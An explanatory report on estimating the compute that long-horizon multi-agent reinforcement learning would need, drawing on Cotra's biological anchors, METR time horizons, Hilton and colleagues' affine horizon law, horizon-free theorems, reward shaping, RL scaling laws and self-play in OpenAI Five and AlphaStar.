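# How much compute long-horizon multi-agent reinforcement learning would need, compared with the budgets available

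## The question, the units and the parts of the calculation

Long-horizon multi-agent reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error on tasks that take many steps and involve other agents, which may also be learning. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries something and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the program to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Researchers used RL to build strong players of Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. More recently, AI companies have used it to make language models better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

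Some forecasters suspect that another class of abilities will need far more compute. These are the abilities to carry plans through over months, work out what a colleague or rival wants, and adjust when the rival does the same. The human brains capable of this evolved slowly, because each trial lasted an animal's lifetime and the other animals were evolving too. If an AI system could acquire these abilities only in a similar way, it might need many orders of magnitude more compute than any training run so far.

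Cotra set out an influential version of this idea in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when "transformative AI" (roughly, AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) might become affordable. She imagined many copies of one agent competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, over episodes lasting several years of the agent's own time. She did not claim that training must take this form. She thought animal generation times were a reasonable first guess at how long the trials would have to be, but listed several reasons the guess might be much too high.

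### From an arcade game to a negotiation

StarPilot is a simple shooting game that Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) used as one of their test cases in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. At each step the agent sees the screen and picks a move. It receives a reward of 1 for every enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. An episode is one attempt at the level, which ends when the agent completes it or an enemy destroys the ship. Training adjusts the policy, a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a move. After each batch of play, the algorithm changes the network slightly so that the moves that led to more reward become more frequent.

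In StarPilot, a good shot earns a reward within moments, so credit assignment (working out which earlier action caused a later reward) is easy. The agent also happens on useful behaviour early, which RL needs because it can only strengthen what an agent already does at least occasionally. RL works well when the agent's initial behaviour covers all the relevant situations (Duéñez-Guzmán, 2024, *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*), but in a large enough world the initial behaviour will not cover them all.

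A long horizon adds a long delay between the agent's actions and its reward. Suppose the agent spends six months negotiating a supply contract for one manufacturer with another. In week three it accidentally reveals that its own side is short of stock, and in month five the other side refuses to move on price. Thousands of messages separate the two events, and the only reward is a single number when the parties sign or walk away.

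In multi-agent training, the agent also faces a counterpart that has its own aims and draws conclusions from the agent's actions. If the counterpart is learning too, a bluff that worked in the first hundred negotiations may stop working in the next hundred. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, in which solving one social task often creates new ones. Other agents could increase the compute needed by making training harder, or reduce it by providing useful lessons, and which effect is larger is an open question.

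### Counting operations

The unit of compute in this report is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a gap of seven orders of magnitude is a factor of ten million.

For scale, a human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and the age of 32, on Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its 2022 language model PaLM, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends in AI. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history together performed something like 10⁴¹ FLOP, again on Cotra's estimate. The biological figures are extremely rough. PaLM's training run, long since surpassed by larger ones, used more computation than a person's brain does by 32, but PaLM could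 not do that person's job, so total compute alone is not enough to judge what a system can do.

For that one has to break the total into parts. The cost of an RL training run is, as a matter of bookkeeping:

total compute = (compute per step × steps per episode × episodes needed × factor for other agents and the environment) ÷ saving from a better starting point

Compute per step depends mostly on the size of the network. Hilton and colleagues count 2 FLOP per parameter (one of the network's adjustable numbers) for a forward pass through a dense layer, and 4 for the backward pass that works out the adjustments. Acting takes one forward pass, and learning from the action takes at least one more forward pass and a backward pass, so each step needs at least 8 FLOP per parameter. The figure is often higher. For StarPilot and related games, the algorithm Hilton and colleagues used went over its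 experience repeatedly, making nine forward and seven backward passes per interaction.

The factor for other agents and the environment accounts for the compute needed to run the world in which the agent practises. Hilton and colleagues treat total compute as proportional to (N + Nₑ) × E, where N is the size of the agent's network, E is the number of interactions, and Nₑ is the size of a network that would take as much compute to run as the environment does. Nₑ can be small for an arcade game, but an environment for negotiation has to include a convincing negotiator. If that negotiator is a network of the agent's own size and only acts, it adds 2 FLOP per parameter to the agent's 8, which makes the factor 1.25. If it also learns, the factor is 2.

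Human counterparts would not add to the compute total, but they are too slow. Cotra points out that episodes lasting years would have to run much faster than real time, so people could supply only a tiny share of the experience and the simulation must supply the rest.

Comparing a network with a person illustrates the saving from a better starting point. In a slowed-down version of StarPilot, a human reaches a score of about 20 after a few episodes. Hilton and colleagues extrapolated from their results that an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions, around 10,000 times as many. They add that the comparison is unfair because the human can already see, while the network must first learn to. They expect the disadvantage to be smaller for a network with useful prior training. The dispute depends partly on how much smaller it would be for planning and for dealing with other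 minds.

Here is the calculation once through, with invented numbers. Let the policy have 100 billion parameters, which makes each step cost about 10¹² FLOP. Let a negotiation take 10,000 steps, let the agent need a million negotiations, and let a learning counterpart double the cost:

10¹² × 10⁴ × 10⁶ × 2 = 2 × 10²² FLOP

If a better starting point cuts the practice needed by a factor of 100, the total in the invented example falls from 2 × 10²² to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even the larger figure is less than a hundredth of the compute used to train PaLM. Cotra's median for her long-horizon scenario is about 10³⁸ FLOP, nearly sixteen orders of magnitude above that larger figure. Both totals use the same identity and differ only because of their inputs.

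The factors in the identity are not independent. If negotiations become ten times longer, the compute needed rises tenfold, provided that the agent still needs a million of them. But the agent can also learn less from each longer negotiation, because the final reward gives less information about any particular message. If it then needs ten times as many negotiations, the compute needed rises a hundredfold.

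The identity also leaves out elapsed time, because it counts only operations. A million six-month negotiations amount to 500,000 years of negotiating, which is feasible only if many run in parallel and all run fast. For this reason, Cotra expected a long-horizon run to need thousands of forward passes per second.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

People in this debate use "horizon" for at least three quantities, only two of which describe training, and this causes much confusion.

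Episode length is how long one attempt lasts. It limits the delay between an action and the rewards it affects, but the delay that matters for learning can be much shorter. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system became a strong player with a horizon of only about two minutes. Cotra attributes this to fast tactical fighting good enough to make up for mediocre whole-game strategy.

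Cotra's effective horizon length is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a human would in a second. Epoch AI explains that for a language model this means three or four words.

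Delayed rewards lengthen the effective horizon, and so do rare rewards, noisy rewards, and situations that seldom arise but matter a great deal. For example, if swings in the price of steel decided most of the outcome of each supply contract, it might take fifty negotiations to see whether a new habit helps. The effective horizon would then be fifty episodes long, whereas in the Dota case it was shorter than one episode.

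Cotra's formula for training compute is F × H × KPᵅ. F is the compute per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length. KPᵅ is the number of horizons that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters P; K and α are constants. The formula corresponds to the first part of the identity above, with H in place of steps per episode and KPᵅ in place of the number of episodes.

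METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" in a different sense. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the difficulty of the tasks a finished model can complete. The evaluators estimate how long human experts need for each task in a large set, mostly software tasks. They then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures and read off the task length, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. The model's own working time is usually shorter. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go where a person would write, test and revise.

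A model can therefore have a long time horizon without any long episodes in its training. A professional might need eight hours to write a program, with much of that time spent on looking things up and on false starts. A model that has learned from a vast body of text, and then from coding exercises lasting a few minutes each, might produce the same program in a few minutes. Its time horizon would rise even though it had never been trained on an eight-hour episode. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a model that has had a million tries at writing a good next sentence and can therefore write a whole essay one sentence at a time.

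AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives a loose guess that 90% of training was next-word prediction and 9% was simple coding problems or short essays. The guess dates from a time when frontier models could handle tasks of about 15 to 60 minutes.

When METR measures time horizons, it doesn't count work as a long task if it splits trivially into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Rising time horizons are therefore decent evidence that short training can carry over to longer work, at least in software.

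They provide hardly any evidence about the negotiation. A researcher at METR (2026), writing about the measure's limitations, observed that all the tasks in the suite were self-contained and none involved a multi-turn exchange with a human, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration. He also reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

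The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that extrapolations of the measure badly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

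METR published an update to the test in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

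### From scratch, or by any route

People on both sides of the debate conflate the compute needed to learn long-range planning and social skill from scratch, by RL alone, with the compute needed to get a system that has those skills by any method.

If training from scratch would work at all, the compute it needs is an upper limit on the minimum needed to build a competent AI negotiator, because training from scratch is one way to build one. It is not a lower limit, because another method might need less. Showing that RL from scratch needs 10³⁸ FLOP therefore would not show that a competent negotiator needs that much. Likewise, a language model that negotiated well would not change how much compute it takes to learn negotiation from scratch.

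Cotra herself described several approaches that would need less compute. For the supply contract, developers could train the agent to imitate transcripts of expert negotiators. An experienced human could reward sensible moves as the agent makes them, before the outcome is known. The agent could learn short steps of explicit reasoning and chain them into a long plan. It might also practise on hour-long negotiations, and most of what it learned might still apply to six-month ones. Karnofsky adds that developers could combine training with ordinary programming, or join up several specialised systems.

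These routes do more than enlarge the last term of the identity. Rewarding each move shortens the wait for feedback, and chaining short steps lets much of the training avoid long episodes. A better starting point also takes compute to produce. The total should include the language model's training run if the developer has to do it first, but if the model already exists for other reasons, the only extra compute is for the RL.

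The methods that need less compute may not be enough to produce a transformative system. Cotra thought that such a system would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does, and she suspected that this ability might come only from long-horizon training. That training also faces practical obstacles. Newsroom America notes that RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success in a six-month negotiation tends to be both. Karnofsky allows that arranging a huge number of tries at the key task may prove prohibitively difficult, in which case even a developer with unlimited compute would have no suitable training to run.

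## How longer horizons raise the compute needed

Longer episodes take more compute to run, and the agent may also need more of them. How many it needs depends on how much it learns from each one and whether it ever succeeds.

### Noise from delayed rewards

Hilton and colleagues used policy gradient methods, a family of RL algorithms. For each action in an episode, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed, then makes the action more likely if the total was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. It cannot separate the rewards that the action caused from the rest, so it credits the action with all of them.

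Suppose the agent sends a routine reminder in week three of the supply negotiation, and in month five the other side gives way because its bank has called in a loan. Training will make routine reminders a little more likely. If another negotiation collapses after the same reminder, training will make reminders less likely. Over enough negotiations, these accidents cancel out, leaving the reminder's real effect.

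The more rewards vary by chance, the more samples an algorithm needs to estimate an action's effect. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so twice the variance requires twice the samples for the same accuracy. The sum of a hundred independent rewards of equal variance has a hundred times the variance of one. An algorithm that credits an action with all hundred therefore needs very roughly a hundred times as many samples as one that could identify the single reward the action affected.

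*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that in real training the variance also depends on how the actions are correlated, what the algorithm treats as the expected reward, and which episodes happen to occur. The horizon alone therefore doesn't give a universal multiplier.

Information theory also helps explain the compute needed. If an episode ends in only a pass or fail, and the agent passes with probability p, the result carries at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, a formula that *bits per sample* applies to RL. That is one bit when the agent passes half the time, about 0.08 bits when it passes 1 time in 100, and about 0.0015 bits when it passes 1 time in 10,000. This limit doesn't depend on the episode's length, so a six-month negotiation yields at most one bit, the same as a six-second one.

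In the invented example of the previous section, 10,000 steps at 10¹² FLOP each come to 10¹⁶ FLOP per negotiation, not counting the counterpart's compute. At a success rate of 1 in 100, each bit of information from the reward takes at least 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A graded reward helps only a little, because a final price with a thousand equally likely values would carry about ten bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the maximum for next-word prediction at 16 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) early in training and a few bits later on. Ten thousand tokens of text could therefore supply tens of thousands of bits. The paper also estimates that RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

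These figures are upper limits on what an episode can teach, but they don't measure how many bits a skill requires. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) accepts the limit of one bit per attempt but adds that RL separates this signal cleanly from noise, because only the features that matter correlate with the reward. By contrast, much of the information in a text is irrelevant to any particular skill. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why RL on language models keeps succeeding when, by the bit count, it should be hopelessly slow. The bit count is therefore a much stronger argument about an agent that has to learn everything from its rewards than about one that needs a small adjustment.

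### The affine law

Hilton and colleagues needed a sensible way to track progress before they could measure the effect of the horizon, because game scores rise unevenly with skill. In StarPilot, for example, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

They therefore measured performance in units of compute. The intrinsic performance of a policy is the least compute needed to train a model of any size, from the same family, to the same average score. If reaching an average of 15 points takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP, every policy that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, even if its own training used ten times that.

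Measured this way, progress followed a power law in every environment they tried, once they excluded the early part of training:

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^p + (E₀/E)^q

I is intrinsic performance, N and E are again the network size and the number of interactions, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. One term on the right is the shortfall from too small a network, and the other is the shortfall from too little experience. Using all the compute to reduce one shortfall leaves the other in place, so each compute budget has a best network size.

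A longer horizon raises the compute needed by making training noisier. In the algorithm analysed, a reward that arrives k steps after an action counts γᵏ as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The horizon length h is defined by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). At h = 1 only the immediate reward counts, and at h = 256 the discount rate is about 0.992.

They then considered a world in which each step is independent of everything before it. Every later reward credited to an action is then pure noise. The variance of this noise is the variance of a single reward multiplied by γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ and so on, which adds up to ¼(h + 1/h − 2). That is zero at h = 1 and about 63.5 at h = 256. It follows that the covariance of the policy gradient, which describes how much the proposed adjustment to the network varies from sample to sample, is approximately

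Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π scales the noise from imperfect credit assignment. Neither depends on h. Once h is more than a few steps, 1/h hardly matters and the variance is a constant plus a multiple of h. The batch size must grow in proportion to the variance to offset it, so the number of interactions needed is also an affine function of h, a + bh.

To test the prediction, they built an environment from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. At each step the agent sees a random digit and earns a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Its answer doesn't affect the next digit, so raising h leaves the task unchanged and only makes the algorithm credit each answer with more irrelevant rewards. They varied h from 1 to 256 and counted the interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy.

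The number of interactions closely followed an affine function of the horizon length h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. At very short horizons, the number fell as h rose, which the researchers suspect was due to poorly tuned training settings.

The constant a greatly affects extrapolation. Suppose a is 100 times b. Going from h = 10 to h = 1,000 raises the requirement from 110b to 1,100b, a factor of 10. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 raises it to 100,100b, a factor of about 91. Under strict proportionality, both factors would be 100. Cotra's definition of effective horizon length builds in proportionality, but Hilton and colleagues consider it unclear whether there are realistic tasks of different horizon lengths for which a is negligible.

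These are counts of steps. If episodes lengthen with h and the total number of steps grows in proportion, the number of episodes stays the same. For long horizons, the affine law therefore supports the milder possibility raised in the previous section, that a negotiation ten times as long takes ten times as much compute to learn, rather than a hundred times.

### How far the measurements reach

The differences between domains were much larger than any in the MNIST experiment. Under Hilton and colleagues' fitted laws, making the best use of compute means training a network of a given size about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on MNIST with a horizon of 1. In earlier work on generative models, the corresponding difference between small images and language was a factor of about 20. Hilton and colleagues think longer horizons are a plausible reason for the variation, but Dota 2 also differs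 from digit recognition in nearly every other respect.

They also compared the Dota 2 agents with people, crudely estimating that a human would need 50 to 500 hours of play to match what an infinitely wide network would achieve after 5 billion interactions. That makes the human 100 to 1,000 times more sample-efficient. As with StarPilot, the human's head start makes this ratio a poor measure of how much the horizon adds to the compute needed. The ratio does show how much other methods might improve on this kind of training.

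The size of the network may add more uncertainty than the horizon. In their experiments, the best network size grew as the compute budget raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. A network a thousand times larger therefore needs about 10^3.75 times the compute if the power is 0.8 and 10^7.5 times if it is 0.4, a difference of almost four orders of magnitude with the horizon held fixed. They don't trust their exact exponents, and they mention the conjecture that careful measurement would give about 0.5 in every domain.

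A more basic limit of the MNIST result is that the task requires neither planning nor exploration. The agent doesn't have to plan because the steps are independent, so nothing it does changes its later situation. It doesn't have to explore because it gets an informative reward at every step, and even random guesses are right one time in ten. The experiment therefore measures only the compute added by noisy credit assignment, while an agent learning to negotiate would also need compute to find out what works.

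### When the agent rarely succeeds

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy task that, although designed for another purpose, shows how quickly the number of tries needed can grow with the horizon. The agent has to pass through a row of states. In each state, one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent choosing at random gets through ten states without a mistake about once in 1,000 tries, twenty about once in a million, and fifty about once in 10¹⁵.

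The compute needed depends heavily on what the agent can observe. If it sees how far it has got, it can remember each mistake and avoid repeating it, so it would solve a lock of 512 states after about 256 mistakes, or roughly 66,000 steps. If it learns only at the end whether the whole sequence passed or failed, it faces about 10¹⁵⁴ possible sequences, too many to search with any amount of compute.

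Most long tasks lie between these cases. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the number of possible solutions to a control problem often grows exponentially with the horizon, but how quickly the number of attempts per success grows depends heavily on how competent the agent already is. If a negotiation requires 20 independent decisions to be right, an agent that gets each one right half the time succeeds about once in a million tries. An agent that gets each one right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of negotiations, which gives it plenty to learn from. With 100 such decisions, even the 90% agent succeeds only once in about 38,000 tries.

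A curriculum can eliminate most of this compute. The developer could start the agent in month five with only the last decision left to make, then move the starting point back one decision at a time. Each decision would take a few tries to learn, so the 20 decisions might take dozens of tries instead of a million. This works only if the developer can construct realistic starting points, including a plausible history of five months' dealings.

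Another approach is to train on short tasks and lengthen them gradually. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. Agents with longer limits learned significantly more slowly because their feedback was noisier. But the agents limited to 5 steps soon overfitted and got worse, and agents with longer limits did better on complex sites that required exploration. The method therefore starts with a short limit, which takes less compute, and increases it during training.

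### What the horizon-free theorems assume

Some theoretical results suggest that a longer horizon need not require many more episodes. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow at least polynomially with the horizon. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* Their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon.

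It does so by reusing experience. Once the agent has recorded what followed a certain action in a certain state, it can reuse that record, instead of trying the action again, whenever another policy would take the same action there. A long episode supplies many such records. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later removed the horizon from the bound, but the new bound grows much faster with the number of states and actions.

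These theorems contradict the claim that longer episodes must also be much more numerous. But an episode of H steps still takes H steps to play, so even if the number of episodes stays constant, total steps grow in proportion to the horizon, as they eventually do under the affine law.

Even the saving in episodes depends on strong assumptions. The total reward per episode must have a fixed limit, the same rules must govern every step, and the world must have a finite number of states that the agent can tell apart. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* that if the rules can differ from step to step, a dependence on the square root of H is unavoidable in general.

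The number of states is the most serious obstacle. Zhou and colleagues bound the regret (the total reward lost compared with always playing the best policy) by roughly √(SAK) + S⁸A³. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. For a tiny world with 100 states and 10 actions, S⁸A³ is 10¹⁹. Since an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, the theorem guarantees nothing until the agent has played about 10¹⁹ episodes, though it might learn far sooner.

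In a negotiation, the state has to include whatever both sides have said that still matters. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible thousand-word transcripts in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and every further word multiplies that number by 50,000. So although the horizon no longer appears in the formula, it still affects the result through S, the number of states. Neural networks handle large state spaces by treating similar states alike, which these theorems do not cover.

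Saving episodes in this way would not reduce the FLOP needed for training. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues evaluates every member of an enormous set of policies, and Zhou and colleagues call a method with the same logarithmic guarantee computationally inefficient.

### Shortening the horizon

Developers try to avoid learning over the full horizon. They often use a value function, a network that predicts how well the rest of the episode will go. If the prediction drops just after the agent reveals its stock shortage in week three, the agent gets useful feedback immediately instead of in month six.

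The value function is usually trained by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the reward received plus the prediction one step later. Information about the final outcome therefore passes back from each prediction to the one before it, along with any errors. Park and colleagues argue that the accumulation of these errors is a main reason why some RL methods stop improving with more data.

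They tested this with offline RL, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of behaviour without exploring. The four simulated robotics tasks were moving a set of cubes, solving two button puzzles, and steering a humanoid body through a giant maze. The records ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps, up to 1,000 times the usual size, and the experimenters checked that the records covered the behaviour needed.

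None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. Several levelled off far below full success as the data grew. Networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, improved results on some tasks but did not solve them.

An experiment on a combination lock task compared predictions updated from one step ahead with predictions updated from 64 steps ahead. The lock had 256 to 4,096 states, and the data covered all of them. With 4,096 states, the 64-step version shortens the chain of updates from 4,096 links to 64. The one-step version built up much larger errors, which grew with distance from the goal, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates did little to help.

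On the robot tasks, updating from several steps ahead substantially improved results in many cases, with the same network size. Hierarchy helped on a different set of tasks. A hierarchical agent has one policy that picks intermediate goals and another that chooses actions to reach them. A task of 10,000 steps could be split into 100 goals of 100 steps each, so neither policy would have to make more than 100 decisions in a row. SHARSA, which Park and colleagues built to shorten both the chain of updates and the chain of decisions, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master all of them.

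These results complicate any estimate that simply multiplies compute by horizon. A method whose performance has levelled off may not reach the goal within any available compute budget, while a better method may reach it without a larger network. However, the evidence comes from robots learning from recorded data, and an agent that gathers its own experience can correct some errors through trial and error.

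*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that rewarding each of a task's n steps, instead of only the final result, cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor on the order of n/ln n. For 10,000 steps, that factor is about 1,000, ignoring constants. If the claim holds, an agent rewarded only for the final result would need many more episodes as the task got longer, which is closer to the hundredfold case than to the tenfold one.

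Feedback on whole segments of an episode gives part of the benefit. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) derives an upper bound on regret when each segment gets a pass/fail verdict, and the bound rises exponentially with segment length. In that model, a long segment can be almost certain to pass whether the agent did well or very well, so the verdict does little to distinguish the two. More frequent verdicts lower the bound, but an upper bound doesn't prove that rare verdicts must lead to such high regret.

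*SOLAR-RL* (2026) measured smaller gains from shaping rewards using the whole course of each attempt. On long tasks, this method reached a success rate of about 0.70, against 0.66 to 0.67 for a standard method. On the longest tasks, it peaked at about 0.66, while the standard method levelled off around 0.58 to 0.60. The advantage grew with the horizon, but neither method came close to solving the tasks. Reward shaping also requires knowing which intermediate steps deserve a reward, and in a six-month negotiation that knowledge is much of the skill the agent is supposed to learn.

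### Predicting larger training runs

If progress in RL follows regular laws, developers can measure them in small runs and estimate what a larger run will achieve. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used the game StarPilot and a harder one, Craftax, in which the agent fights enemies and descends through a series of levels.

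Performance was measured with an adapted version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. Two agents play the same set of levels separately, and the agent with the higher score on a level wins it. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with a lead of that size wins roughly four levels out of five.

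These lines were fitted to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and then tested on larger runs. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predictions were off by about 40 points, too high in StarPilot and too low in Craftax. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, 100 times the largest run used for fitting, the predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. The average game score was much harder to extrapolate than Elo.

The Craftax run at 10¹⁹ FLOP scored 54.0%, while the previous best published score was 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames of experience, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent. A simple algorithm with much more compute can make large gains on a game that requires many steps.

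The later gains look less regular, however. With the network size chosen by the fitted law, Elo in Craftax rose by only about 120 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly half the gain expected from the line. In StarPilot it rose by about 210. Each game has only one point at the top end, so this could be noise or the start of a slowdown. The tests also stop nineteen orders of magnitude short of Cotra's 10³⁸ FLOP, and Zheng and colleagues did not vary the horizon.

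They also found that in Craftax, a larger network outperformed a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, did worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and did better again at 10¹⁵. They attribute this to the game's structure. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is easy and earns rewards. Later, agents learn to find the entrance to the next level, which earns more, and they largely stop fighting because the first level doesn't require it. Since the agent replaces one skill with another, it needs no extra capacity, and the smaller network benefits from training on more experience for the same compute.

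Whether one source of reward suppresses learning from another in this way depends on how the environment arranges its rewards. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue against assuming that scaling laws exist for arbitrary RL environments. In a negotiation, for example, an agent might learn to extract quick discounts and stop building the trust needed for a better contract. A trend fitted to its early progress would not show how much compute it needed to recover.

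## How other learning agents raise or lower the compute needed

The measurements in the previous section come from agents that learn alone in worlds with fixed rules. Other learning agents take compute to run and make old experience less useful, but they can also save compute by providing practice that gets harder as the agent improves.

### Running the other agents

A simulated market might have ten traders, each a network with N parameters. One trader is learning and the other nine are frozen, so they act but their parameters no longer change. If the learner uses 8N FLOP per step and each frozen trader uses 2N, the total is 8N + 9 × 2N = 26N FLOP per step, or 3.25 times what the learner needs by itself.

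The formula of Hilton and colleagues, which makes total compute proportional to (N + Nₑ) × E, gives the same answer. The nine frozen traders need 18N FLOP per step, as much as training a network of 2.25N parameters, so Nₑ is 2.25N and the sum in brackets is 3.25N. Hilton and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that, when training from scratch, it is usually inefficient to use a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment. If a learner with 1 billion parameters practises against a frozen negotiator with 100 billion, the negotiator takes 96% of the compute, so making the learner five times larger would raise total compute by about 15%.

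If all ten traders learn separately, the total rises to 80N, ten times the learner's own share. If they are all copies of one network, each market step gives that network ten traders' worth of experience, so the compute per useful step stays at 8N, provided the ten points of view are equally informative. Training an agent against copies of itself is called self-play, and it largely cancels the doubling for a learning counterpart in the first section's invented example.

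The number of agents therefore raises compute only modestly, unless a developer needs hundreds of different learners. Having each agent search ahead before it acts can add far more. AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm for board games, learns by playing against itself and searches many continuations before each move, which requires running its network many times per move. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents with about 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass, so playing the games took about 99.9% of the compute.

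### When the opponent changes

When both sides learn, they can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent plays thousands of rounds against an opponent that favours rock, and learns to play paper. The opponent then switches to scissors, so what the agent learned from those rounds now makes it lose. The agent moves to rock, the opponent to paper, the agent to scissors and the opponent back to rock. Between them they have used compute to learn six changes of strategy, and neither plays better than at the start.

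Developers often treat the other agents as part of the environment so that they can use single-agent algorithms. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct when the other agents have fixed policies but wrong when they are learning. Learning agents also rule out the theorems in the previous section that relied on reusing old records to reduce the number of episodes needed, because a record of what followed an action is valid only while the other agents behave the same way.

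OpenAI had trouble with stale experience when training OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system at first collected whole games before learning from them. By the time the data was used, it could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and the resulting adjustments were often useless or destructive. In later small-scale tests, a delay of only a few minutes slowed training significantly. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. Most opponents in these games were copies of the learner, so the tests don't separate the effect of a changing opponent from that of the agent's own changes.

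Keeping old versions of the agent as opponents is a simple way to protect against cycling through the same strategies. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones. This adds little compute. In a two-player game, self-play takes 16N FLOP for two useful steps of experience, one from each side, while a game against a frozen opponent takes 10N for one. An 80/20 mix takes about 8.2N per useful step, 3% more than the 8N for pure self-play.

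Fictitious self-play goes further and trains the agent against an even mixture of all its past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. By the same count, running the frozen opponents adds 25% to the compute. Games against weak old versions add more, because the agent no longer learns much from them.

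DeepMind measured this trade-off for AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) compared training methods in a simplified setup with a fixed number of steps. Pure self-play reached an Elo rating of 1519, against 1143 for fictitious self-play. But the self-play agent forgot more. Its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with roughly 70% for fictitious self-play.GIving half the games to self-play and half to past versions, with the hardest ones chosen more often, did well on both measures.

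In the full AlphaStar system's league, DeepMind trained three exploiters alongside each main agent, one only to find that agent's weaknesses and two to find weaknesses in the whole league, so it trained four learners for every agent it wanted to keep. In the simplified setup, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1824, a difference that corresponds to winning about five games in six.

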